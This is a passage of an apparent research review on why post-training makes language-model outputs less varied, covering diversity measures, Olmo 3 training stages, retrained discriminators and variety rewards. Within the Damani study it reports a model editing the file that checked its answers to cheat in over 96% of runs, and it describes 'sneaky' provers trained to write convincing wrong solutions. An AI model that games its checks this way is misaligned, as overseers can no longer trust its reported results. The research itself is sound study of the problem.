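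Longer answers make the problem worse. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measure variety as the effective number of valid answers a model gives, divided by the number that exist. They assume that each word in the ranking is less probable than the one before it by a constant factor, and that all valid words rank above all invalid ones. If the model must almost never produce an invalid answer, its variety is then at most about

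$$2^{-m},$$

where *m* is the number of points at which a valid answer could continue in more than one way. With ten such points, the model effectively uses no more than one valid answer in a thousand. Real probabilities follow this pattern only roughly, but the researchers found a similar trade-off in 14 models. They leave open which training stage causes it.

### Finding a fair comparison

A similarity of 0.8 is far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to unrelated requests, but some of that gap is expected, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, some vocabulary and usually a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief.

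They used responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such pairs, depending on how they identified different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Even with min-p sampling, 61% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8, so a real effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had plotted the answers and described two groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label 2,150 of the original study's answers and found that 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. Rivers were therefore even more dominant than the original description implied, although the remaining answers contained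 many rare comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

Rewording the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés, brought out some of this variety. Among answers that expressed a recognizable idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

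None of this shows whether people would give more varied answers. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and many human writers might favor it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected most submissions came from chatbots.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares 23 models with people, using about 90 human answers in each of 13 languages. In every language and on every similarity measure, repeated answers from one model were more alike than answers from different people. This is the relevant comparison if many people consult the same chatbot instead of thinking for themselves, but it doesn't show that a model repeats itself more than one person would if asked the same question many times.

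### Similar meaning, different form

Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so they can miss differences that readers notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and only 0.14 with those of form. A measure that matches the two answers sentence by sentence did better on meaning, at 0.61.

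Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 recent models on 25 measures, including vocabulary, grammar, layout and stock phrases at the beginning and end of an answer. Since these measures use different scales, the researchers converted each to a common score:

$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{intra}}$ is the average distance between one model's answers to a request, $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the distance between different models' answers to it, and $D_{\text{random}}$ is the distance between answers drawn at random from all requests and models. A score of 1 means two models' answers differ no more than one model's own answers do, and a score of 0 means they differ as much as random answers do.

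| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Sentence-by-sentence content | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.70 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.24 |
| Stock openings | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |
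| Stock closings | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.10 |

The models tended to express similar content in different words, and each had its own way of starting and ending an answer. The high embedding score calls for some caution because most of the random pairs answer different requests. Measured directly, the distance between outputs from two models is about 1.7 times the distance between outputs from the same model.

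The trend over time also depends on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five open families released in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures where that similarity changed significantly. But different models moved further apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the gap between them changed significantly. The embedding distance between models shrank by 10%, while the sentence-by-sentence distance grew by 10% and the difference in their use of stock closings grew by 169%. The models varied in size and design from year to year, so these trends can't be attributed to tuning alone.

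If all verifiers shared a preference, it should pull models toward the same form as well as the same content. This seems to have happened with lists, which reward models and raters both like, as the differences between models in using them shrank by 40%. Openings and closings did not become more alike in this way, so if tuning shapes them, each developer must be rewarding or imitating something different.

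### Lighthouse keepers named Elias

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German, each based on five pictures or a list of what the pictures show. With ordinary prompts, a model gave its most frequent name to more than a fifth of its named characters on average. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the most common names in all four languages.

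Two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time. Asking the models to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference. Giving each model a list of its 20 most common names to avoid reduced the figure to about 1.6%, but other names then became common, such as Hemlock in the stories by Google's Gemma. The models also invented more names, and the share of names in the English stories that appear in a US register of given names fell from 52% to 20%.

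A better method was to have the model write a story with blanks for the names, suggest five sets of names and choose one using a running count of names already used. This reduced repetition by 95% and kept the share of registered names closer to its original level, at 44% in English. The models could therefore produce many plausible names, but an ordinary request for one story did not lead them to use the less likely ones.

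The favorite names in the stories are not especially typical of real people. In French, Leo was the most common name in both the stories and the birth register, but 16.6% of the characters had the name, compared with 0.7% of the babies. In each of the other three languages, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in the register.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked for the source of such habits in training data. They gave four models bare requests such as "Write a story" and collected 20,000 stories. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", and more than half featured a lighthouse. The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

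One of the four models was from the Olmo family, whose developers publish their training data. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in the data used to tune Olmo 3, and only 3.9% of them contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preferred answers used for DPO and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that tuning steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories, which would leave lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

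The rising share suggests that preference data contributed, but the evidence is incomplete. DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred ones. If the rejected answers mentioned lighthouses just as often, DPO probably would do little to make lighthouses more common. The overall share may also be misleading, because many requests in the data ask for particular characters or plots. A model given only the request "Write a story" might mainly imitate the few examples that answered similar requests.

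### Rewriting what people have written

Many people use chatbots to polish texts they have already written. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT's release. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite the texts, using prompts such as requests to rephrase them or correct their grammar. Then they measured how much the complexity of the writing varied from text to text.

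They report that rewriting reduced this variance by 21% to 50%. The variance fell most, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit stories. But of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and source that they present in detail, two showed reductions of less than 20%, and in one, Llama 3's grammar corrections to the abstracts, the variance rose by 23%.

Classifiers trained to infer authors' traits, such as age, personality or political affiliation, from the original texts also did worse on the rewritten versions, though still better than chance. Their errors tended toward judging authors to be older, male and Democratic. The language models therefore seem to pull different people's writing toward a particular style, as one would expect if they applied a single standard of good prose.

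Sourati and colleagues tested three tuned models but not their base versions. Their experiment shows that editing with these chatbots narrows the range of styles, but it doesn't show whether tuning is the cause, because a base model that favored the most probable wording might narrow the range too.

Sourati and colleagues also found that the complexity of Reddit stories, local news articles and paper abstracts varied less after ChatGPT's release. Variance among the abstracts was already declining before the release, and then declined faster. The share of text that a detector attributed to AI helped predict later declines in variance for the Reddit stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles.

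### Variety at each stage of Olmo 3

To find out which stage of training removes variety, one needs copies of the same model from before and after each stage. Karouzos and colleagues used 13 such copies of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters. They come from three branches that start from the same base model:

- **Think** learns to reason at length before it answers. Its two teachers in supervised fine-tuning were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
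- **Instruct** answers directly. It starts from the fine-tuned Think model and goes through another round of fine-tuning on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and then through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Its six versions train on mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mix.

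The models completed 15 tasks, including summarizing, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. Karouzos and colleagues used the three measures of variety described earlier (embedding distance, distinct *n*-grams and the Vendi score) and added a fourth, which uses a classifier to judge whether two answers contradict each other. For the Think models, they measured the final answers without the reasoning.

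The table shows how much embedding distance each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's and averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Branch | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended up with about the same variety but lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the fine-tuning data, since imitating only two teachers left Think with little variety for DPO to remove. DPO removed about a tenth of the variety left in Think, compared with more than a third in Instruct. They suggest that once a model's answers are nearly alike, the preferred and rejected answers are too similar for DPO to change much.

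Instruct's fine-tuning increased variety, although the figure for that stage doesn't show it. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had only 38% of the base model's variety, and the broader data raised this to 62%. Fine-tuning can therefore also increase variety, at least in a model that has already lost much of it.

The outputs lost variety in meaning more than in wording. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 distinct answers out of 16 to about 1.8, while *n*-gram variety held steady or rose. On a set of story prompts, the Think model's *n*-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its stories were more formulaic than the base model's, but an AI judge preferred them more than 97% of the time. Think lost the most variety, nearly 80%, on questions about values and common misconceptions.

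Writing out a chain of reasoning does not seem to cause the similarity among Think's answers. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip the reasoning, variety hardly changed, although accuracy fell by 8 to 32 percentage points on tasks with checkable answers.

RL-Zero's 93% figure for variety may reflect training that changed the model less, so it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety when the model skips the earlier stages. On grade-school mathematics problems, the base model answered 56% correctly and the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. An AI judge rated RL-Zero's stories no better than the base model's. A model that behaves much like the base model is likely to keep most of its variety.

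In the Instruct branch, reinforcement learning had a much stronger effect on the same grade-school problems, removing 37% of the base model's variety. This stage rewarded answers that passed an exact check and had no KL penalty, so the loss of variety did not require a learned preference for typical answers. The result fits the explanations by Sinha and colleagues and by Dymetman, in which training concentrates the model's outputs on correct answers it already produces often or easily.

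Results from other model families also show that no one training stage always reduces variety the most. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the effective number of candidate words at each step as a model writes stories. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, supervised fine-tuning cut this number by 42% and DPO cut it by 21%, while in the 13-billion-parameter version the cuts were 15% and 26%. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured how predictable each new answer is to a language model given the previous ones, and found that the variety of the smaller Olmo 2's answers fell at every stage.

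Different models' outputs can keep converging after supervised fine-tuning. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that answers to open-ended questions are already strikingly similar at that stage. But when Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with Tulu 3, the embedding distance between the two fell further, from 0.252 after fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so similar preference data may explain part of the drop. Over the same stages, the models became less alike in their use of headers and stock openings.

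### Removing wrong answers and narrowing right ones

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated how much of the fall in embedding distance among all answers, $D_a$, also appears among the correct ones, $D_c$:

$$\text{share due to narrowing}=\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{tuned}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{tuned}}}.$$

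Suppose the average distance between the base model's answers is 0.30 overall and 0.20 among the correct ones, and tuning reduces both figures to 0.10. The overall distance fell by 0.20 and the distance among correct answers fell by 0.10, so half of the overall drop comes from correct answers becoming more alike. The other half comes from the removal of errors.

The share varied greatly by task. It was 83% for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a required format, and between 57% and 64% for mathematics. On two sets of programming exercises, it was 38% and less than 10%. Tuning therefore mostly removed errors from the programs, but it also removed many good ways of following instructions.

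When a model's correct answers become less varied, developers gain less accuracy from sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model run without its reasoning both answered about 49% correctly. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. Karouzos and colleagues found the same pattern across the mathematics tasks.

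Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked a different question, which is how many different usable outputs a person gets from a fixed number of attempts. They wrote 108 programming tasks that specify the input but leave the program's purpose open. A program counts as valid if it runs on every test input without an error, and two programs count as the same if they always give the same results. The simplest version of their measure is

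$$\frac{\text{number of different valid programs}}{\text{number of attempts}}.$$

If a base model writes 16 programs, of which four are valid and all four are different, it scores 4/16, or 0.25. A tuned model that writes 16 programs, of which 12 are valid and do eight different things, scores 8/16, or 0.5, even though its valid programs repeat one another more.

On measures that ignore quality, outputs from models tuned by DPO or reinforcement learning were often less varied than those from base models or models with supervised fine-tuning alone. But the tuned models produced more distinct valid programs, because many more of their programs worked. When Shypula and colleagues compared only valid programs, those from the tuned models were less varied, which agrees with the narrowing that Karouzos and colleagues found.

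The tuned models also did better on 100 creative writing prompts when the scoring included quality. An AI judge graded both the stories' quality and their similarity, so its preferences may have favored the tuned models. The programming result is more reliable because it depends only on running the code.

Tuning may thus increase the useful variety for someone who wants ten working programs or ten decent story ideas. This is less reassuring when millions of people each take a chatbot's first answer, because the variety among those answers would depend on how alike the good ones are, rather than on how many different ones the model could produce in 16 attempts.

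### The missing test of a reward model

The Olmo 3 comparison doesn't show how much a learned verifier contributes, because no stage isolates tuning against a reward model trained on human preferences. The reinforcement learning stages of Think and Instruct use exact checks. The DPO pairs for Think come from Delta Learning, which typically pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's. Instruct adds DPO pairs that reflect a GPT model's judgments, but it also makes several other changes.

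Verifiers may also have shaped the supervised fine-tuning data, because the models that generated it (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT models) had all been tuned. Any variety those models lost to reward models or judges would show up in Olmo 3 as a loss from fine-tuning, so the 62% can't be used to estimate how much variety imitation alone removes.

Training on human answers avoids this problem. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) did so for mathematics exercises and essay feedback, using both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In most cases the variety of teaching approaches improved only slightly, though the training was brief. The exception was fine-tuning on essay feedback, where the model overshot the human rate of asking questions, including them in 41.5% of its comments compared with 27% in its training data. Its vocabulary also became less varied. Imitation can evidently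 exaggerate a feature of the examples even when no verifier rewards it.

Shypula and colleagues included models tuned by reinforcement learning from human preferences, such as Meta's Llama 2 chat models. But their fine-tuned version of Llama 2 came from a different developer, so the two differ in more than the reward model. A cleaner design would train several copies of one model and change only the verifier. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) does this with 36 reinforcement learning runs, in groups of six that share questions and prompts and differ only in their reward model. However, its questions have fixed answer options, so it is better suited to studying which views a model adopts than how varied its writing is.

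The human ratings in *Artificial Hivemind* provide indirect evidence about reward models. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers from 1 to 5 and collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers, 31,250 annotations in all. They compared these with scores from 56 language models, based on how predictable each answer was, and with scores from six reward models and four AI judges. All three kinds of score matched the average human rating less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

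Jiang and colleagues worry that reward models give different scores to answers that people consider equally good, so that tuning favors one of them for no good reason. Under the formula for the KL optimum, even small differences in score can have large effects.

However, a lower correlation is weak evidence for this. Keeping only answers with similar ratings removes most of the real differences in quality, so the scorer's errors matter more. A correlation of 0.6 over all answers would fall to about 0.35 on a subset with half the spread in ratings, even if the scorer's errors were no larger there. Answers that divide people also tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, which narrows the range further. To predict what tuning will do, it would be more useful to know how differently a reward model scores answers that people rate equally, and whether it usually scores the more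 typical answer higher.

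## Verifiers that are retrained and rewards for variety

Developers can investigate why a model's outputs are alike by changing one part of its training and checking whether variety returns. If the cause is a fixed verifier that keeps rewarding the same features, a verifier that changes during training should help. If the cause is the objective, developers could keep the verifier and change what the generator maximizes. If the cause is narrow data, broader data should help even without a verifier.

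A remedy can also work without removing the cause, since a large enough bonus for variety would make outputs more varied regardless of what had made them alike.

### How a retrained discriminator penalizes an overused output

If developers keep retraining a discriminator to tell human examples from a generator's outputs, its score for an output depends on how often the generator currently produces that kind of output. Suppose people produce outputs of kind *z* with probability ρ(*z*) and the generator does so with probability π(*z*). The best possible discriminator then estimates the probability that a person made the output as

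$$D^*(z)=\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}.$$

For example, suppose that 10% of human stories have an ominous tone, compared with 2% of the generator's. The discriminator gives ominous stories a score of 0.83 and other stories 0.48. If it stayed fixed, the generator could maximize its reward by writing only ominous stories. Retraining changes the scores as the generator changes:

| Ominous share of generated stories | Score for ominous stories | Score for other stories | Average reward |
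|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Once the share of ominous stories passes 10%, they score lower than the others, which pushes the share back down. The average reward is highest when the generator matches the human proportions.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the family of image generators that includes StyleGAN, use this design but have still suffered from mode collapse. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that this happens because each generator update follows the current discriminator without accounting for how the discriminator will respond. In the example, a generator that reacted fully to the first scores would jump from 2% ominous stories to 100%. After retraining, the other stories would score higher, and the generator would jump to 0%. It could keep switching without producing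 a mixture.

In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues reduced the problem by simulating several steps of the discriminator's training and updating the generator against the resulting discriminator. Ten or fewer simulated steps made a noticeable difference, although the discriminator would need tens of thousands to respond fully. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) proposes a penalty that similarly steers the generator away from outputs the discriminator could easily learn to reject.

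In GANs, outputs can become alike even when the verifier (the discriminator) does not consistently score one kind of output higher than others. This is called mode collapse, and it happens because the generator and discriminator are trained alternately.

### Adding human examples to a fixed reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined a retrained discriminator with a separate test of success. An output that fails the test gets no reward, and the reward for one that passes is the discriminator's estimate of how likely it is to have come from the human examples. To prevent the kind of switching seen in GANs, they trained the discriminator on both recent and older outputs. They also paused its training whenever it became too accurate.

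One task was to fix bugs in Python programs, with unit tests as an exact checker. When Damani and colleagues rewarded the model only for passing the tests, it learned to rewrite programs from scratch, against its instructions. With the discriminator, it made small edits like those of human programmers, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests alone.

In the second task, the model wrote stories, and an AI judge compared each one with a human story. Training with the discriminator raised the model's win rate from 2% to 22%, according to a different and stronger judge. Training on the first judge's verdicts alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less variety. More than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other training methods. With the discriminator,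 the stories had a wider range of features such as genre, tone and pacing, in proportions closer to those of human stories.

The third task tested whether the model would cheat. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, but it could edit the file that checked its answer. About 10% of the demonstrations, which came from another AI model, cheated this way. With the discriminator, the share of problems the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%, and it cheated about 1% of the time. Without the discriminator, it cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. In the run with the discriminator, cheating also rose briefly around the thirtieth training step, then fell to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognize it as a sign that an output came from the model being trained.

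The story results suggest that the verifier is a cause of sameness, because optimizing against a fixed judge produced a narrow, exaggerated style. But the successful version kept the same judge and added information from 25,000 human stories. Damani and colleagues did not test a fixed discriminator, so the benefit may come from the human examples as much as from retraining the discriminator.

The discriminator also needs the right input. When it was given full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the model's stories grew longer and shorter by turns during training. Damani and colleagues therefore gave it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead. Their measure of variety covers similar features, so it may miss sameness in details that the descriptions leave out, such as characters' names.

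Wu, Brade and colleagues (2026) also used a retrained discriminator in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*. They added its score to the rewards for musical coherence used to train a model that accompanies live musicians. They report that this prevented a collapse to trivial accompaniments and made the music more varied.

### Retraining an image reward

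In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 with the preference score PickScore as the reward model, and retrained PickScore as well. They took it as a sign that the generator was exploiting the reward whenever its images scored higher on average than a set of high-quality reference images. They then trained PickScore to score the reference images higher and the generated ones lower.

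The generator's score on the original PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 reached with a fixed reward model. But expert raters preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons with the generator trained on the fixed reward model. A KL penalty worked less well, since it limited the score to 21.84 and made the images look worse.

Retraining did not remove all of PickScore's biases, and the images were still somewhat lower in quality than the untuned generator's. Mao and colleagues got better results by replacing PickScore with a small classifier built on DINO, a network that had learned general visual features without preference ratings. Raters preferred the quality of these images in 93.5% of comparisons with images from a generator tuned on the fixed PickScore.

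These results suggest that the verifier is a cause of distorted images, because changing it improved quality while the training method stayed much the same. They provide little evidence about how similar the outputs are to one another, which Mao and colleagues did not measure. The reference images came from another image generator, so matching them could even make outputs more alike.

### Solutions written for a small verifier

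Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, deliberately shaped outputs to suit a learned verifier. They wanted a large model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that people could easily check, so they trained it against a much smaller model. Each round has two steps:

1. A new verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and from all earlier rounds.
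2. The large model, called the prover, learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that do so.

The next verifier is trained on the sneaky solutions, which expose the current verifier's weaknesses. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing errors.

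Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover with only an exact checker. The prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as training continued.

In the prover-verifier game, people checked solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and they were correct much more often. Subtle errors in the sneaky solutions also became harder for people to spot, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

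*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover whose solutions were easier to check got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the one trained only on correctness.

The method worked with verifiers that used between about one thousandth and one sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poor training settings might explain both failures.

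This is the clearest evidence that a verifier's limitations can shape how a model writes. A small verifier seems to score solutions higher when it can follow their steps, while an exact checker checks only the final answer. But Kirchner and colleagues measured how easy solutions were to check, not how varied they were. A verifier could reward clear writing and still allow many different proofs.

Kim and Lee largely avoided the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One learns to solve the problems, and the other rewrites its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answer. The rewrites were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the original solutions and 22.3% for those from a model trained with the ordinary game. The rewrites also became shorter and more structured over the rounds, though Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier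 to check. The form of the solutions therefore seems to depend on the verifier, while the loss of accuracy came at least partly from training one model to do both jobs.

In a related method, the verifier learns to find specific mistakes. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic to pick out a claim that was likely to be false, which a separate fact-checker then tested. On short biographies, a model trained this way reached a factual precision of 0.889, compared with 0.723 for one trained with a fixed reward model. This suggests that fixed reward models miss errors, but the study did not measure variety.

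### Rewarding variety directly

Developers can also keep the verifier unchanged and add a reward for variety, much as MARA changes rewards to make good answers more equally likely. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of other answers in its batch that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes use the same pun and the other two are distinct, the two that match each keep two thirds of their score and the others keep all of theirs. A classifier trained on human judgments decides which answers count as the same.

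They tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model with the same reward model, with and without this change:

| Model | Win rate on general requests | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before further tuning | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Tuned for quality with GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Tuned for quality and variety | 55.2% | 5.49 |

The second row provides part of the evidence missing from the Olmo 3 comparison. Tuning one model against one reward model cut the number of distinct answers by 61%. The wording stayed almost as varied, so counting distinct *n*-grams would have missed most of the loss.

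The change in objective seems to explain the recovery in the third row, because the reward model was the same. A reward model's preferences evidently don't have to make answers alike if the objective also rewards variety. But the reward model may still be biased towards typical answers, since the bonus could outweigh that bias without removing it. The classifier that supplied the bonus was also trained on the same human judgments as the benchmark's classifier, which may make the method look better than it is.

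Models can exploit rewards for variety too. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for one place to buy a wallet and says not to explain the reasoning. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Amazon" four times. After training for variety, it named three different shops in four answers but added a long explanation to each. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that rewarding variety alone can encourage irrelevant, malformed or wordy answers, so its method rewards variety only in answers above a quality threshold and penalizes excessive length.

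### Matching a target distribution

Another approach is to specify how probability should be divided among good answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, draw a batch of answers and give each one a target share based on its reward:

$$p(y_i)=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}.$$

In a batch with two correct answers (reward 1) and two wrong ones (reward 0), α = 0.5 gives a target probability of 44% for each correct answer and 6% for each wrong one. If the model currently gives one correct answer 60% and the other 20%, the added training term lowers the first and raises the second. Ordinary reward maximization has no term that evens them out.

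They tested this on optimization problems, such as finding short routes, where a program can check and score every solution. On text problems, solutions averaged 43.9% of the quality of a near-optimal baseline, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On problems presented as images, they averaged 43.1%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO.

This suggests that the objective is the cause, because the rewards came from an exact checker rather than a learned preference. The evidence about variety is indirect, however, because the measure is solution quality.

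The study attributes the collapse to *reverse* KL divergence, which penalizes a model for producing answers that are unlikely under the target, whereas *forward* KL divergence penalizes it for missing answers that are likely. Both are zero only when the model matches the target exactly, so the choice matters only if the model can't represent the target or training stops before reaching it. This fits Dymetman's explanation, in which a model converges on the correct answers that are easiest to represent.

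### When the highest-scoring answers are alike

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that DAPO, the best of the reward-maximizing methods it tested, did better on moral dilemmas than FlowRL, which matches a distribution. With Qwen2.5-7B, DAPO scored 0.67 on everyday dilemmas and FlowRL 0.60, compared with 0.37 before training. FlowRL still beat two other reward-maximizing methods, PPO and GRPO. Moral dilemmas seem suited to distribution matching because thoughtful people defend different answers, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues had expected FlowRL to do better than the reward-maximizing methods.

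They then took 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions and mapped them by meaning. In the six cases they show, answers to mathematics problems formed several groups, while answers to moral dilemmas mostly clustered together. In one dilemma, a brand offered a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for praising a poor dress. Six answers, two from each of three tuned models, all weighed the same two options and recommended an honest but constructive review, along with a private message to the brand.

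The researchers conclude that training on moral reasoning doesn't necessarily need methods that seek variety. The scores only weakly support this, because they measure the average quality of answers, not their variety.

If a verifier gives high scores only to similar answers, a model trained to match the distribution of its scores will also produce similar answers. Changing the objective is not enough in that case, because the similarity comes from the verifier or the question itself.

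We can't tell which from this study. The rewards came from a small AI judge that learned to imitate GPT-5's verdicts on lists of criteria. Such lists may favor answers that mention every consideration and end in a compromise, even if a firmer answer is equally defensible. Most good answers to these dilemmas may also really be alike, or the models may rarely have written good alternatives for the judge to score. The researchers say the result may depend on how one defines the reward.

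### Changing the training data

Supervised fine-tuning uses no verifier, so experiments with it can test the influence of data separately. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning teaches a model both how to answer and what to write about. Learning how to answer is useful, but learning what to write about can narrow the model's range if the examples cover few subjects.

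They separate the two with annotations, which are short descriptions of a text's topic, setting and other content. During pretraining, the model learns to write an annotation before each document. During fine-tuning, it learns to write a response that fits a given annotation, with no loss on the annotation itself. When a user asks for a story, the model first chooses an annotation from the broad range it learned in pretraining, then writes the story in the style it learned from fine-tuning.

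With a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the base model and an ordinary fine-tuned one. Springer and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning on more examples made outputs less varied. Both results are evidence that the data causes the loss of variety.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that more examples can also restore variety. They measured how often two answers to the same question match, which is $\sum_i p_i^2$ for answers with probabilities $p_i$. If a model tells four jokes with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, two draws match 30% of the time. If people tell the four equally often, two draws match 25% of the time, so the ratio of the model's match rate to people's is 1.2. A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself too much.

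On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models tested started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought all four close to 1. On programming exercises, where similarity was measured by structure instead of exact matches, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64. Fine-tuning moved them towards 1 from both sides, making some models more varied and others less varied.

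They also proved that the gap between the model's and people's rates of coincidence is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{people}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}})}.$$

If the divergence falls to 0.01, for example, the rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A model that imitates its data closely enough must therefore reproduce the data's variety.

This explains why more examples had opposite effects in the two studies. Skobelev and colleagues' examples came from many different people, so learning them better brought the models closer to human variety. Springer and colleagues' fine-tuning examples were less varied than the pretraining data, so learning them better made the models' outputs less varied.
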